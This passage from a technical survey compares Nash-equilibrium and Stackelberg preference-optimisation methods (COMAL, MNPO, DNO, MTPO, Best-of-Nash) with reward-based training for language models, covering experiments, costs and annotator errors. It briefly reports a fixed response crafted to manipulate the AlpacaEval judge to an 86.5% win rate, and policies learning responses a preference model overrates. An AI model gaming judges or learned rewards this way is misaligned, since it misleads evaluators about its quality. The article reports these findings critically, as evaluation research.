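In small games, researchers can calculate exploitability and check whether it falls. Liu and colleagues tested several methods on a game with three responses, where b beats a 90% of the time, c beats b 90% and a beats c 80%. Iterative DPO, iterative IPO and SPPO all spiralled away from the equilibrium. INPO settled at a point that a rival policy could still exploit. COMAL's exploitability fell by many orders of magnitude over several thousand updates.

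Zhou and colleagues found that EGPO converged linearly with exact updates, as their theorem predicts. Its advantage was greatest at τ = 0.01, the weakest penalty they tried. Nash-MD levelled off at a higher error, as expected with a constant step size, and the policy-gradient version converged only when the penalty was strong.

Chen and colleagues compared methods on random games, using 10 responses for tabular policies and 100 for neural networks. OMWU converged linearly in all the tabular games and also performed best with neural networks, though less smoothly. Most of these games were built to have an equilibrium that uses every response, which favours OMWU. The regularised methods stopped at an error that depended on the penalty.

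ONPO failed to converge in these games, although its exact update is the same as OMWU's. The difference must come from the implementation. ONPO approximates each update by minimising a loss, using ten gradient steps in the experiment, while OMWU takes a single gradient step designed to match the exact update. SPPO and MPO, which also minimise a loss in each round, failed to converge too, even after an extensive search for better settings. When training a network, the accuracy of each update can therefore matter more than which convergence theorem applies.

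Looking ahead may also be less effective with networks. In the small-network test by Tiapkin and colleagues described earlier, EGPO's trial step did not stabilise training. Their own method in that test, Nash Prox, penalises the network for moving away from a slowly updated copy of itself, and updates that copy more slowly as training goes on.

### Runs on language models

Nobody can calculate a language model's exploitability, because that requires finding the best possible opponent. The experiments therefore measure win rates against the starting model or against models trained with other methods, which are only indirect evidence of convergence.

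Liu and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B for 18 rounds, which is unusually long for this field. They split UltraFeedback's instructions into six parts, so the 18 rounds made three passes over the data. The annotator averaged the preference probabilities from two reward models, which can produce cyclic preferences. They used the same annotator to compare every checkpoint with a fixed set of finished models.

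On Llama, iterative IPO and INPO improved for six rounds and then got much worse in the seventh. A stronger penalty for moving away from the previous policy prevented this but limited how good the models became. COMAL, which updated its reference policy after every sixth round, kept improving and won 60% of comparisons against iterative IPO's best checkpoint and 64% against INPO's.

Other explanations fit this result at least as well as the instability that the theory predicts. A policy that circles should lose to some opponents while getting better against others, but these checkpoints got worse on average against the whole set. The seventh round was also the first to reuse old prompts. Liu and colleagues suspect that Llama's extensive earlier training made it easy to damage. COMAL switched to the stronger penalty after the sixth round, while each version of the other methods kept one setting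 throughout, so COMAL's advantage may come from the schedule rather than the moving reference.

The Qwen runs are a cleaner comparison because all methods used the same penalty and training stayed stable. COMAL won 57% of comparisons against iterative IPO and 58% against INPO. These results support moving the reference policy, although INPO's fixed reference also kept it closer to the starting model.

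These step sizes were far larger than the theory allows. The weaker penalty corresponds to η = 500 and τ ≈ 0.0007, but the mirror descent theorem would allow a step size of only about 0.0013. A network trained briefly on each batch doesn't complete such a large step, so the real updates were smaller by a large but unknown amount.

MPO's results come from shorter runs. Wang and colleagues trained a two-billion-parameter Gemma model for safety, and GPT-4o preferred its answers to the starting model's on 52% of questions after one round, 70% after two and 80% after three. A version with a fixed reference policy did worse. Both findings fit the theory, but a policy that circles can also keep improving against its starting point for several rounds. A moving reference also lets the policy move further from its starting point, whether or not it approaches an equilibrium.

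Zhou and colleagues trained another two-billion-parameter Gemma model for ten epochs with each of several methods and selected each method's two checkpoints with the highest win rates against the reference policy. EGPO's two checkpoints beat those of every other method. Only Nash-MD's pair included the final epoch, so for the other methods the selection discarded the final policy, which is the one a last-iterate guarantee covers. MPO did slightly worse than Nash-MD against the reference policy but beat Nash-MD in direct comparisons. Zhou and colleagues call this non-transitive behaviour, but it isn't a cycle, because both methods beat the reference policy.

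Nash Prox is the most controlled test of a proximal penalty, since it differs from online IPO mainly by adding a penalty for moving away from the slowly updated copy. A four-billion-parameter Gemma model trained with Nash Prox won 56.3% of comparisons with online IPO and 53.4% with online DPO, as judged by a larger Gemma model. The 99.9% confidence intervals are ±1.7 percentage points, which account for chance in the comparisons but not for differences between training runs. The result suggests that the penalty helps training, but it could do so by reducing noise even if online IPO wasn't circling.

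A developer could test for cycling more directly by comparing all the checkpoints from one run with each other. If training is cycling, a late checkpoint should lose to some earlier ones. The developer could also freeze the final model and train a new opponent to beat it, which would give a lower bound on the model's exploitability.

Even then, a network might have no equilibrium to settle at. The guarantee that one exists requires the set of policies to be convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members, and the set a fixed-size network can represent generally isn't. If only the three policies from the earlier example with the numbers 1 to 9 are available, none of them is an equilibrium on its own. The equilibrium is a random choice among the three, which for language models means keeping several checkpoints.

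## What changes when the game has more players, more turns or a fixed order of moves?

In the games described so far, two players each write one response to a prompt without seeing the other's, and the same annotator compares the two. Researchers have also tried adding players, letting one player see the other's response, comparing complete conversations, and solving the game without training the model. Each change addresses a limitation of the basic game, but most of the experiments changed other things at the same time, so their results can't be attributed to the new game alone.

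### Several opponents at once

A policy that trains against one opponent may learn to beat that opponent and little else. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*, argue that this makes training oscillate, and that real preferences come from many sources at once. Their method, MNPO, has n players. Player i's payoff is the expected value of

P(y_i ≻ all the other players' responses) − τ KL(π_i ‖ μ).

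The solution is again a Nash equilibrium. The update, however, uses average pairwise win rates instead of group comparisons:

new π_i(y) ∝ (geometric mean of the other players' π_j(y)) × exp(η × average of P(y ≻ π_j) over the other players).

If all players share one preference model, these payoffs are still constant-sum, because the win rates within each pair add up to one and the n average win rates therefore add up to n/2. The two-player guarantees don't automatically carry over, because the minimax theorem covers only two players. But players who start from the same policy stay identical, for the same reason as the two players in SPO, so the update becomes plain self-play for any number of players. Wu and colleagues state that the average policy approaches an equilibrium at a rate of 1/√T, which is the guarantee SPO already had.

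Extra players can therefore matter only if they differ from each other. In the time-dependent version, TD-MNPO, they are checkpoints from earlier rounds, each with its own weight. But these checkpoints enter the loss only through the log-ratios, while both responses in every training pair come from the current policy. As with online IPO and INPO, judgments of these pairs measure win rates only against the current policy. In the terms used for those methods, the old checkpoints are anchors rather than opponents. Wu and colleagues count INPO as a three-player method on the same basis, because its loss contains the current and reference policies.

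The experiment on adding players used Gemma-2-9B, an open-weight model. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 54.3% with two players, 57.3% with three and 57.4% with four. Training lasted three rounds, so a fourth player could exist only in the last one. A grid search set how much weight each past checkpoint received, so versions with more players had more settings to choose from. INPO, with its three "players", scored only about one point below TD-MNPO. The annotator was a reward model, whose preferences can't contain cycles. The results may show that anchoring to several checkpoints helps training, but they don't show that a multiplayer game captures preferences that a two-player game misses.

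A second version, HT-MNPO, gives each player its own annotator, so the game is no longer constant-sum. Suppose one player's annotator always prefers the shorter answer and the other's always prefers the longer. If the first player writes short answers and the second writes long ones, each wins every comparison according to its own annotator. If they swap styles, both lose every comparison. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their convergence guarantee doesn't cover this game.

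The payoffs give these players no reason to compromise either. When a player's annotator is a reward model, as in the experiments, the player's best response is whatever that reward model scores highest, regardless of what the other players write. The players influence each other only through their anchors, each of which is a mixture of the other players' policies. Going from two reward models to three raised AlpacaEval scores by 1.8 to 3.9 points, but a third reward model adds information whether or not training is a game. A fairer test would include a single policy trained on the average of the three reward models' scores.

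### A leader and a follower

When preferences form a cycle, a Nash equilibrium policy has to randomise, which is awkward for applications that need consistent answers. Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, avoid this by fixing the order of moves. A leader π answers the prompt. A follower ω then sees the prompt and the leader's response y, and writes a response y′ that should beat it. Without penalties, the objective is

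max over π of min over ω of E[P(y ≻ y′ | x)], with y ~ π(· | x) and y′ ~ ω(· | x, y).

The solution is a Stackelberg equilibrium. In the basic game, moving first was not a disadvantage because the opponent knew only the probability of each response. Here the follower sees the response itself, so the leader gains nothing by randomising. In the A-B-C game, the leader's options are as follows.

| Leader's response | Follower's best reply | Leader's win rate |
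|---|---|---|
| A | C | 40% |
| B | A | 20% |
| C | B | 30% |

The leader always answers A, the response that is hardest to beat. Because it never varies its answer, it is guaranteed a win rate of only 40%, compared with 50% for the Nash mixture.

With KL penalties for both players, the equilibrium is unique and has a simple form. The follower's best policy is

ω*(y′ | x, y) ∝ ω_ref(y′ | x, y) exp(P(y′ ≻ y | x)/τ_F),

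where ω_ref is the follower's reference policy and τ_F is the strength of its penalty. This formula doesn't depend on the leader's policy. Each of the leader's responses therefore has a fixed score, namely its win rate against the follower's reply, and the leader's task is ordinary RLHF with that score. Cycles cause no trouble, because the score only has to measure how well a response withstands a reply, not reproduce every pairwise preference.

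The follower is also useful after training. If a user rejects the first answer, the follower can revise it, then revise its own revision, without further feedback. Pásztor and colleagues consider a population split equally between people who rank three responses A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, and a user whose favourite is A. The Nash policy picks each response a third of the time, so it produces A within two attempts with probability 56% and within three with probability 70%. If the leader instead picks the first response at random and the follower revises it, they produce A within two attempts with probability 67% and always within three.

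This advantage comes entirely from not repeating an answer. A policy that sampled at random but skipped rejected responses would do equally well. The follower may also not help when preferences have no cycle. In the earlier example, three of the five labellers prefer y₃ to either alternative, so the leader answers y₃. The follower's best reply is also y₃, because a tie is better than a loss, so the two people who rank y₃ last would get it every time.

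The training algorithm, StackelbergGDA, updates both policies by gradient steps but moves the follower faster, so the leader learns against replies close to the best available. For tabular policies, the average policy over training is guaranteed to converge, but the latest policy is not. In practice, one network plays both roles, and the follower's prompt contains the leader's answer and an instruction to improve it.

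Pásztor and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open-weight model, and compared the result with versions trained by Nash-MD-PG and by RLOO, a reward-based method. Their preference model combined five attributes of an answer, such as correctness and verbosity, as if each were a separate annotator, so its preferences could contain cycles. The preference model served as both annotator and judge.

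| Win rate against | Starting model | RLOO | Nash-MD-PG | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash-MD-PG | 72.1% | 60.7% | – | 49.7% |
| Leader | 73.4% | 61.3% | 50.3% | – |
| Follower | 80.0% | 65.6% | 59.4% | 60.5% |

The leader does no better than Nash-MD-PG, so the whole gain comes from the second answer. The gain also doesn't seem to come from a cycle. In the A-B-C game, the follower's reply C beats A but does much worse than A against B, whereas the trained follower did better than the leader against every opponent. This suggests that its answers were better by the preference model's standards.

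The follower could improve other models' answers too. Its revisions won 80% of comparisons with the starting model's answers and 60% with those of Nash-MD-PG. When Nash-MD-PG revised its own answers, the revisions won only 49%. But only the Stackelberg model had been trained to revise. The experiment shows that this training helps, but a reward-based or Nash model might benefit just as much from it.

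A larger run with an eight-billion-parameter Llama model had no Nash baseline. The follower's revisions scored 44.6% on AlpacaEval 2.0 with length control, where a judge evaluates the answers, compared with 35.0% for the leader's answers. But the revisions scored lower on IFEval, which checks whether answers obey explicit instructions, with 61.9% compared with the leader's 71.7%.

### Whole conversations

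A chatbot without enough information should often ask a question before answering. An annotator who compares the question with a direct answer may well prefer the answer, because the benefit of asking appears only later. In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Lang, Calandriello and colleagues, 2024), the annotator therefore compares two complete conversations that began with the same prompt. Each player's payoff is the probability that its conversation wins, minus KL penalties summed over all its turns. The user's replies come from a fixed environment that neither player controls. As in the single-turn game, the penalties ensure that there is exactly one equilibrium.

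Multi-turn preference optimisation (MTPO) needs a value for each reply, even though the annotator judges only finished conversations. It uses a function Q(x_h, y), where x_h is the conversation up to turn h. Q is the expected win rate if the policy replies y and then continues as usual, minus the penalties from turn h onwards. The rival conversations start from the original prompt, not from turn h.

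The A-B-C game shows why the starting point matters. Suppose one reply leads to conversation B and another to conversation C, while the opponent's conversations are usually A. An annotator who compares the two continuations prefers B 70% of the time. But C beats A 60% of the time and B beats A only 20% of the time, so the policy should choose the reply that leads to C.

The update is the same as INPO's, applied at every turn with Q in place of the win rate. Lang and colleagues prove that the latest policy converges to the regularised equilibrium. This is the proof mentioned in connection with Nash-MD, under the name of the paper's first author, Shani. For conversations of H turns, the bound is

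KL(π* ‖ π_t) ≤ 32HB² / (τ²(t + 1)),

where B limits the size of Q and is at most the larger of 1 and 4τH log(1/μ_min). Here μ_min is the smallest non-zero probability that the reference policy gives to any reply. For long replies μ_min is tiny, so the second term usually dominates and the bound grows with the cube of the number of turns. Ten turns make it a thousand times weaker than one turn does. The version for neural networks uses policy gradients and omits the penalty for moving away from the previous policy, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

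In the main experiment, from 2024, a model played a teacher explaining a topic to a simulated student, whose preferred way of learning the teacher didn't know. Google's Gemini Ultra wrote the original dialogues and labelled the preferences, and T5 models with 770 million or three billion parameters learned the two roles. Some baselines learned from comparisons of single replies. For half of these baselines, the annotator estimated each reply's effect on the conversation, and for the other half it saw both conversations played out to the end. Another baseline, multi-turn RLHF, fitted a Bradley–Terry score to complete conversations.

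Multi-turn RLHF won about 60% of comparisons with either kind of single-turn RLHF. Both sides used reward scores, so this is good evidence that feedback on complete conversations helps, with or without a game. The game did worse than RLHF in the single-turn setting, where Nash-MD won 37% and 43% of comparisons with RLHF trained on the same kinds of labels. Lang and colleagues suspect that Nash-MD moved further from the reference policy while optimising for inaccurate preferences.

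With complete conversations, MTPO won 57% of comparisons against multi-turn RLHF. A variant that plays against Nash-MD's mixture won 59%, and 86% when the models had three billion parameters and Gemini Ultra was the judge. The comparison is fairer than most because these methods share the same optimisation procedure. But MTPO differs from multi-turn RLHF both in using a preference model instead of a reward model and in playing against itself.

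A second task suggests that the preference model may account for much of the gain. A car dealer had to sell at the highest price, and preferences followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly, so there were no cycles. With exact feedback, ordinary reinforcement learning on the price earned an average reward of 58.4, slightly more than MTPO's 57.1. When both methods had to learn their feedback model from preference data, MTPO earned 58.6 and RLHF 53.2. MTPO did better only with learned feedback, which suggests that the preference model generalised better. The models in both tasks were small even for 2024, and no people took part in the conversations.

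### The equilibrium without training

Developers who can reach a model only through an API can't train it with any of these methods. Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026), in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, instead solve the original game, without KL penalties, separately for each prompt. Their Best-of-Nash algorithm has four steps:

1. Sample N complete responses from the model.
2. Ask a preference model to compare every pair.
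3. Find the equilibrium of the resulting table of win rates. This is a linear program, which chooses the mixture of responses with the highest worst-case win rate.
4. Draw the final answer from that mixture.

If the samples were A, B and C, the third step would give the equilibrium mixture calculated at the start. The equilibrium covers only the N samples, so the method can't produce a good answer that the model never generated.

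With N = 64, each prompt requires 64 responses and 2,016 comparisons. Nash Mirror Descent, the second algorithm, replaces the linear program with a series of self-play updates on the same table and averages the resulting policies. This solves the table faster for large N, but it requires just as many responses and comparisons, which probably use most of the compute.

The theory bounds the duality gap of Best-of-Nash at 3εC, where ε is the preference model's typical error on pairs of responses from the language model, and C is the inverse of the probability of the language model's least likely response. With three equally likely responses and an error of 0.01, C is 3, and Best-of-Nash needs 64 samples to guarantee a gap of at most 0.09. If any response has probability e^(−50), C is at least e^50 and the bound is too large to be useful. Hosseini and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can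 improve on this bound in the worst case by more than a constant factor.

In the experiments, a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B model answered 100 prompts from each of three datasets. DeepSeek-V4-Flash compared its answers with reference answers, and a draw counted as half a win. The Borda rule in the last column picks the sample with the highest average win rate against the other samples, without calculating an equilibrium.

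| Dataset | One sample | Best-of-Nash | Nash Mirror Descent | Borda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | 62.9% | 73.5% | 73.1% | 72.5% |
| HelpSteer2 | 44.1% | 68.8% | 67.8% | 67.9% |
| UltraFeedback | 23.9% | 48.8% | 46.7% | 45.7% |

Choosing among 64 samples clearly helps, but the equilibrium adds only one to three points over the Borda rule, which could easily be chance with so few prompts. In 74% of the sets of 64 samples that Hosseini and colleagues examined, one response beat all the others, so the equilibrium was that response. They argue that this reflects the data and doesn't make the equilibrium redundant. That is fair in general, since the Borda rule has no guarantee when preferences are cyclic, but a developer would lose little by using the Borda rule on these datasets.

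They also trained a reward model and a preference model from the same base network on the same data. When selecting from 128 samples, the reward model had a 64% win rate and Best-of-Nash had 68%. The Borda rule wasn't tested here, so the four-point difference may come from the pairwise comparisons alone.

In a final test on a 0.6-billion-parameter model, Best-of-Nash with 64 samples scored 50.5%, while fine-tuning with Nash-MD-PG scored 41.5%. However, the fine-tuned model writes only one response per prompt once it is trained, but Best-of-Nash needs 64 responses and 2,016 comparisons for every new prompt.

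## Do these methods beat reward-based training on language models?

These methods usually beat reward-based training in the papers that introduce them. But the equilibrium method often also has fresher samples, a different annotator or more tuning than the reward-based method. When the reward-based method trains on fresh samples too, the lead shrinks and sometimes disappears. All of these comparisons differ in something besides the training target.

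Reward-based training covers reinforcement learning on a reward score, as in RLHF, and also DPO and its variants, whose losses come from the Bradley–Terry formula or resemble it.

### A tuned comparison from 2024

Calandriello and colleagues compared six methods on summarisation, each starting from the same small model. Reinforcement learning used a reward model, while the other methods used a preference model of the same size trained on the same human comparisons. The researchers searched over penalty strengths for every method, then trained each one three times with its best settings. PaLM 2 judged the summaries.

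| Method | Win rate against reinforcement learning on a reward score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Online IPO | 79.1% | 1.2 |
| IPO-MD | 77.8% | 0.4 |
| Nash-MD-PG | 72.9% | 2.0 |
| Online SLiC | 72.8% | 1.0 |
| Online DPO | 72.7% | 2.0 |

SLiC is similar to DPO, but its loss has a different shape. Neither SLiC nor online DPO is designed to find the equilibrium, yet both beat reinforcement learning as often as Nash-MD-PG did. Online DPO won 52.0% of direct comparisons with Nash-MD-PG, with a standard deviation of 4.1 points. Nash-MD-PG's large lead over reinforcement learning therefore probably doesn't come from seeking the equilibrium.

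Two other differences could explain the result. All five methods used the preference model, and the way checkpoints were selected favoured them. Calandriello and colleagues chose the reinforcement learning checkpoint at 10,000 steps by how well it did against the starting model. They then chose every other method's checkpoint, from runs of up to 30,000 steps, by how well it did against that reinforcement learning checkpoint.

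Online IPO's 61% win rate against online DPO is better evidence for an equilibrium method, since both used the same preference model and generated new samples during training. But online IPO beat Nash-MD-PG by about the same margin, even though those two methods have closely related targets, so the loss function may matter more than the target.

### Chat benchmarks

Wu and colleagues more recently compared MNPO with methods including DPO and SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no reference policy. All the methods started from Gemma-2-9B-it. The annotator for MNPO was the reward model ArmoRM, and GPT-5-mini judged the finished models.

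| Training | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.2% | 45.0% | 6.49 |
| DPO | 54.4% | 45.6% | 6.87 |
| SimPO | 55.2% | 45.0% | 6.87 |
| SPPO | 56.0% | 43.9% | 6.86 |
| INPO | 56.1% | 48.0% | 6.95 |
| MNPO | 57.3% | 52.3% | 7.03 |

MNPO has a clear lead on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests. The other equilibrium methods do less well. INPO beats DPO by about two points on the two win-rate benchmarks. SPPO beats DPO on one but trails it on the other, where it also scores below the starting model.

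The table has no error bars, but Tsai and colleagues report standard errors of up to 1.9 points for raw win rates on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, not counting differences between training runs. A lead of one or two points is therefore weak evidence. Wu and colleagues found that the best settings changed between rounds, so how much each method was tuned could matter as much as its loss function.

The MNPO paper reports that its trained model beats some much larger models on Arena-Hard, including Tulu-2-DPO-70B and Mixtral-8x22B, but the starting model already did so before this training.

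### The effect of fresh samples

The COMAL experiments show how much of the lead over DPO could come from fresh samples. Liu and colleagues trained DPO and IPO in one stage, on pairs sampled from the starting model, while iterative IPO, INPO and COMAL collected new pairs in every round. The table gives each method's win rate against DPO, as judged by the training annotator, and its scores on two benchmarks judged by GPT-4.

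| | Against DPO, training annotator | AlpacaEval, GPT-4 | Arena-Hard, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3-8B-Instruct:** starting model | 7.6% | 25.0% | 21.3% |
| DPO | 50.0% | 48.6% | 33.0% |
| IPO | 47.2% | 48.7% | 38.9% |
| Iterative IPO | 78.6% | 50.6% | 43.8% |
| INPO | 73.5% | 51.6% | 41.0% |
| COMAL | 78.6% | 53.5% | 41.3% |
| **Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned:** starting model | 9.3% | 14.7% | 22.3% |
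| DPO | 50.0% | 34.8% | 54.3% |
| IPO | 50.2% | 33.4% | 53.2% |
| Iterative IPO | 76.7% | 42.9% | 64.5% |
| INPO | 76.4% | 39.8% | 62.2% |
| COMAL | 79.5% | 42.2% | 63.0% |

IPO and iterative IPO use the same loss. In the Llama runs, Liu and colleagues evaluated both after one pass through the instructions, which took iterative IPO six rounds. Iterative IPO won 79% of comparisons with IPO. The main differences were that iterative IPO sampled new pairs and reset its reference policy after each sixth of the data. When IPO and DPO used samples from the starting model only, they were almost level, so changing the loss alone made little difference.

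Tsai and colleagues cite two other papers with similar findings. Tang and colleagues (2024) attributed the advantage of online over offline training mainly to sampling from the current policy. Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) found that refreshing the samples every few updates worked about as well as doing so continuously and much better than never doing so.

The COMAL tables don't include iterative DPO, which also collects fresh samples, or reinforcement learning on the reward scores. They therefore can't show whether the equilibrium methods have an advantage beyond what they gain from fresh samples.

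### Against PPO and iterative DPO

Wang and colleagues included both missing baselines when they tested MPO. Each method started from the same fine-tuned Llama-3-8B. PPO, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, and iterative DPO both used a reward model trained on the same data as MPO's preference model.

The two annotators were about equally accurate on RewardBench, a test of whether a model picks the better of two answers. The preference model was ahead by 0.6 to 1.9 points in three categories and behind by 1.3 in the fourth. A large difference in annotator quality is therefore unlikely to explain the results.

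MPO scored highest on MixEval-Hard, which matches real user queries with questions from existing benchmarks. Iterative DPO generally came next, ahead of PPO. This is the most direct evidence that an equilibrium method beats reward-based training that uses fresh samples. But Wang and colleagues mostly kept the default settings for both baselines. Iterative DPO also did better with training pairs chosen from eight samples instead of four, so more samples might have narrowed the gap.

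The experiments described earlier give mixed results. Nash Prox narrowly beat online DPO, and MTPO beat RLHF on complete conversations, but Nash-MD lost to RLHF on single replies.

### Better answers from a teacher

DNO also has the advantage of the teacher's answers in its training pairs. Tsai and colleagues' Llama model, trained without such answers, had the same length-controlled win rate as their DPO baseline, 37.0%. The runs differed in data and amount of training, so the match could be a coincidence. Still, five fresh samples per prompt and three rounds of self-play didn't give the model a visible lead over DPO.

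A fair test of DNO would give the reward-based method the same answers. Sharma and colleagues (2024) found that fine-tuning directly on GPT-4's answers did better than the AI-feedback pipelines they studied. Tsai and colleagues mention this result but didn't run that control themselves. Their fine-tuned baseline was trained on UltraFeedback's older answers, and after ten passes it scored 24.0%, below the untrained model's 31.7%.

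### Reasoning, knowledge and safety

Training a model to win a judge's comparisons can make it worse at other tasks. In the COMAL experiments, this depended strongly on the starting model and on how recently the samples were generated. The table shows the Llama results for school maths (GSM8K), general knowledge (MMLU), varied reasoning problems (BBH) and programming (HumanEval).

| | GSM8K | MMLU | BBH | HumanEval |
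|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 77.0 | 63.5 | 66.4 | 79.2 |
| DPO | 73.5 | 62.7 | 51.0 | 65.6 |
| IPO | 74.0 | 63.1 | 53.4 | 65.3 |
| Iterative IPO | 71.5 | 64.4 | 62.6 | 77.7 |
| INPO | 73.0 | 64.7 | 61.7 | 77.4 |
| COMAL | 77.5 | 64.9 | 63.3 | 77.2 |

DPO lost about 15 points on reasoning and 14 on programming, while the three iterative methods lost much less. IPO lost nearly as much as DPO without making the Bradley–Terry assumption, so that assumption doesn't explain the difference. DPO and IPO both trained only on samples from the starting model.

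On Qwen, by contrast, all five methods raised the maths score from 77.5 to about 91, and none lowered the reasoning or programming scores. The iterative methods raised the reasoning score by five to seven points, compared with one or two for DPO and IPO.

Wu and colleagues report that MNPO has the highest averages among the single-annotator methods for Gemma, but a few questions account for the lead. On seven tests of instruction following, knowledge and common sense, MNPO averages 71.1 and DPO 70.7. The difference comes from GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, where MNPO scored 33.3% and DPO 29.3%. These percentages match the 198-question version of the test, on which the gap is eight questions. Without GPQA, DPO averages slightly higher than MNPO.

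The maths and programming average is even more fragile. MNPO solved one of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, for a score of 3.3%. DPO, SimPO, SPPO and INPO solved none. Without that one problem, SPPO's average would be slightly higher than MNPO's, but Wu and colleagues treat the AIME result as evidence of superior mathematical reasoning.

DPO and all three equilibrium methods scored within a point of the starting model's 70.8 on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, while SimPO fell to 63.4. On this test, the equilibrium methods seem to preserve factual accuracy about as well as DPO.

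MPO's scores on general benchmarks also barely changed. Over four rounds, its average on the six tests of the Open LLM Leaderboard rose from 33.2 to 34.0. Its score on BBH, a reasoning test, rose by almost three points, but its score on MuSR, which tests multi-step reasoning over stories, fell by about one and a half.

Safety improved much more when Wang and colleagues trained for it directly. A separate model, not used in training, gave each answer a harm score, with lower scores meaning safer answers. On one set of prompts, a small Gemma model's average score fell from 6.4 to −11.4 over three rounds. With the same number of prompts but no self-play, it fell only to −4.2. This supports updating the opponent during training, but the experiment had no reward-based baseline. GPT-4o also judged the model to have improved, but it was instructed to put harmlessness ahead of helpfulness, so a more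 cautious model could win without being more useful.

### What a judge's score can show

When the annotator used in training also judges the finished model, a high win rate shows that training worked for that annotator's preferences, but not that other judges would agree. In the COMAL experiments, the annotator preferred the final Llama model to DPO in 79% of comparisons. If GPT-4 had agreed, and if one Bradley–Terry score per model described the results, COMAL would have scored about 78% on AlpacaEval. It scored 53.5%, five points above DPO. Liu and colleagues used the same annotator for training and evaluation to test how well each method optimises a known preference function.

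A different judge can still favour a model trained on text from the judge itself or from a closely related model, a bias called preference leakage. Tsai and colleagues cite Li and colleagues (2026), whose leakage score averaged about 24% when the same model generated the training data and judged the results, and 3% to 9% when two models from one family did so. These figures come from other experiments, so one can't simply subtract them from DNO's scores. But in the main DNO re-implementation, GPT-4o both generated the training data and judged the results, which is the arrangement with the most leakage. GPT-5-mini and ArmoRM come from different developers, so leakage is less of a problem in the MNPO comparison.

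The ranking can also change with the choice of opponent and with whether win rates are adjusted for length. Tsai and colleagues compared their Llama models with the older GPT-4-0613 as well as with GPT-4o. Against GPT-4-0613, DPO had a length-controlled win rate of 66.4%, above DNO's 61.4% after one round and 64.9% after two. DNO overtook it in the third round, with 70.2%. On raw win rates, DNO was ahead from the first round, with 68.5% to DPO's 54.1%, but its answers were at least 50% longer.

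AlpacaEval can also rank models differently from other benchmarks. In Wu and colleagues' results, the nine-billion-parameter Gemma scored 50% on AlpacaEval before further training, while Llama-3.3-70B scored 29%. The larger model was well ahead on Arena-Hard and MT-Bench.

A model can score highly on AlpacaEval without answering the question. Tsai and colleagues cite Zheng and colleagues (2025), who wrote one fixed response designed to manipulate the judge, submitted it for every prompt and achieved a length-controlled win rate of 86.5%. A high score alone therefore can't establish that answers are good, although this doesn't mean that the trained models cheat, and ordinary training might never find such a response. Benchmarks with known correct answers are harder to manipulate this way, and on those the equilibrium methods' advantage over DPO is either small or appears where they also trained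 on fresher samples.

### What training costs

A reward model needs K queries to score K responses to a prompt. Comparing every pair takes K(K − 1)/2 queries, each containing two responses. Five responses require ten comparisons instead of five scores, and 16 require 120 instead of 16. If the prompt has 200 tokens and each response has 400, the annotator reads 3,000 tokens to score five responses and 10,000 to compare all pairs, or 20,000 to compare each pair in both orders.

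Most practical methods avoid some of this cost.

| Method as tested | Policy responses per prompt | Annotator's work per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a reward score | 1 | 1 score |
| Online IPO or online DPO | 2 | 1 comparison |
| SPPO | 5 | 10 comparisons |
| INPO | 8 | 11 comparisons |
| DNO | 5, plus a teacher's answer | 1 query that rates all six |
| COMAL | 5 | 5 scores from each of two reward models |

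COMAL's language-model runs use two reward models to score five responses, then average the two models' preference probabilities for each of the ten pairs. A single Bradley–Terry score generally can't reproduce these averages exactly, but they still can't form a cycle, because the response with the higher sum of the two scores always wins more than half the time. These runs therefore don't test how the methods handle cyclic preferences.

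In the original DNO experiments, GPT-4's ratings cost far more than anything else. But in each round of the DNO re-implementation, generating responses took three to four hours on four A100 GPUs, rating them took only about two hours with parallel requests, and training took six to eight. The iterative methods in the COMAL comparison each took about 100 hours for 18 rounds on eight A6000 GPUs, and COMAL's compute per round differed from the others' by only a few percent.

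Tuning multiplies the computation needed. Calandriello and colleagues needed about 36 hours on 16 of Google's TPU chips for a run of 30,000 steps. They searched over five penalty strengths for online IPO. For IPO-MD and Nash-MD-PG, they also had to choose between two mixture weights, which made ten combinations for each method.

Storing a frozen opponent takes much less memory than training the model. Training all the weights of an eight-billion-parameter model typically takes about 128 gigabytes for the weights, gradients and optimiser state. A frozen copy takes only 16 gigabytes, and MPO needs just one. PPO also keeps a reference policy and usually trains a second network to estimate future rewards, so it can need more memory than MPO.

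DNO, INPO and MNPO need only the probabilities that older policies gave to existing responses. A developer can calculate these in advance, one policy at a time, and store them. Tsai and colleagues trained only small add-on matrices. They switched these off whenever they needed the reference policy, so they didn't have to load a second copy of the model. Nash-MD is more demanding because it needs both the current and reference policies for every token its opponent generates.

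### Adoption

Developers can build some of these methods with standard open-source tools. Tsai and colleagues implemented DNO, SPPO and their baselines with TRL, Hugging Face's post-training library. They found no public implementation of DNO. Wang and colleagues built MPO on the open Safe-RLHF code, and Wu and colleagues released the code for MNPO. Liu and colleagues argue that COMAL needs few changes to an existing pipeline, mainly an outer loop that updates the reference policy.

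Reward-based training has a much longer record in deployed systems. Wu and colleagues list InstructGPT, Claude and Gemini as products of pipelines based on the Bradley–Terry model. *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a model trained with pairwise verdicts but without self-play. The experiments that compare equilibrium methods with DPO or PPO are still smaller, with policies of at most nine billion parameters.

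## How much do errors in the preference model matter?

Small errors in the preference model can change the equilibrium policy a lot while only slightly reducing how often it wins comparisons. Large errors on a few unusual responses are more dangerous, because the policy can learn to produce the responses that the preference model overrates.

### A small error in the A-B-C game

Suppose C beats A 60% of the time, but the preference model gives a different probability for this pair. Its probabilities for the other two pairs are correct.

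| Model's estimate of P(C ≻ A) | A | B | C | Best rival's true win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 (correct) | 33.3% | 16.7% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
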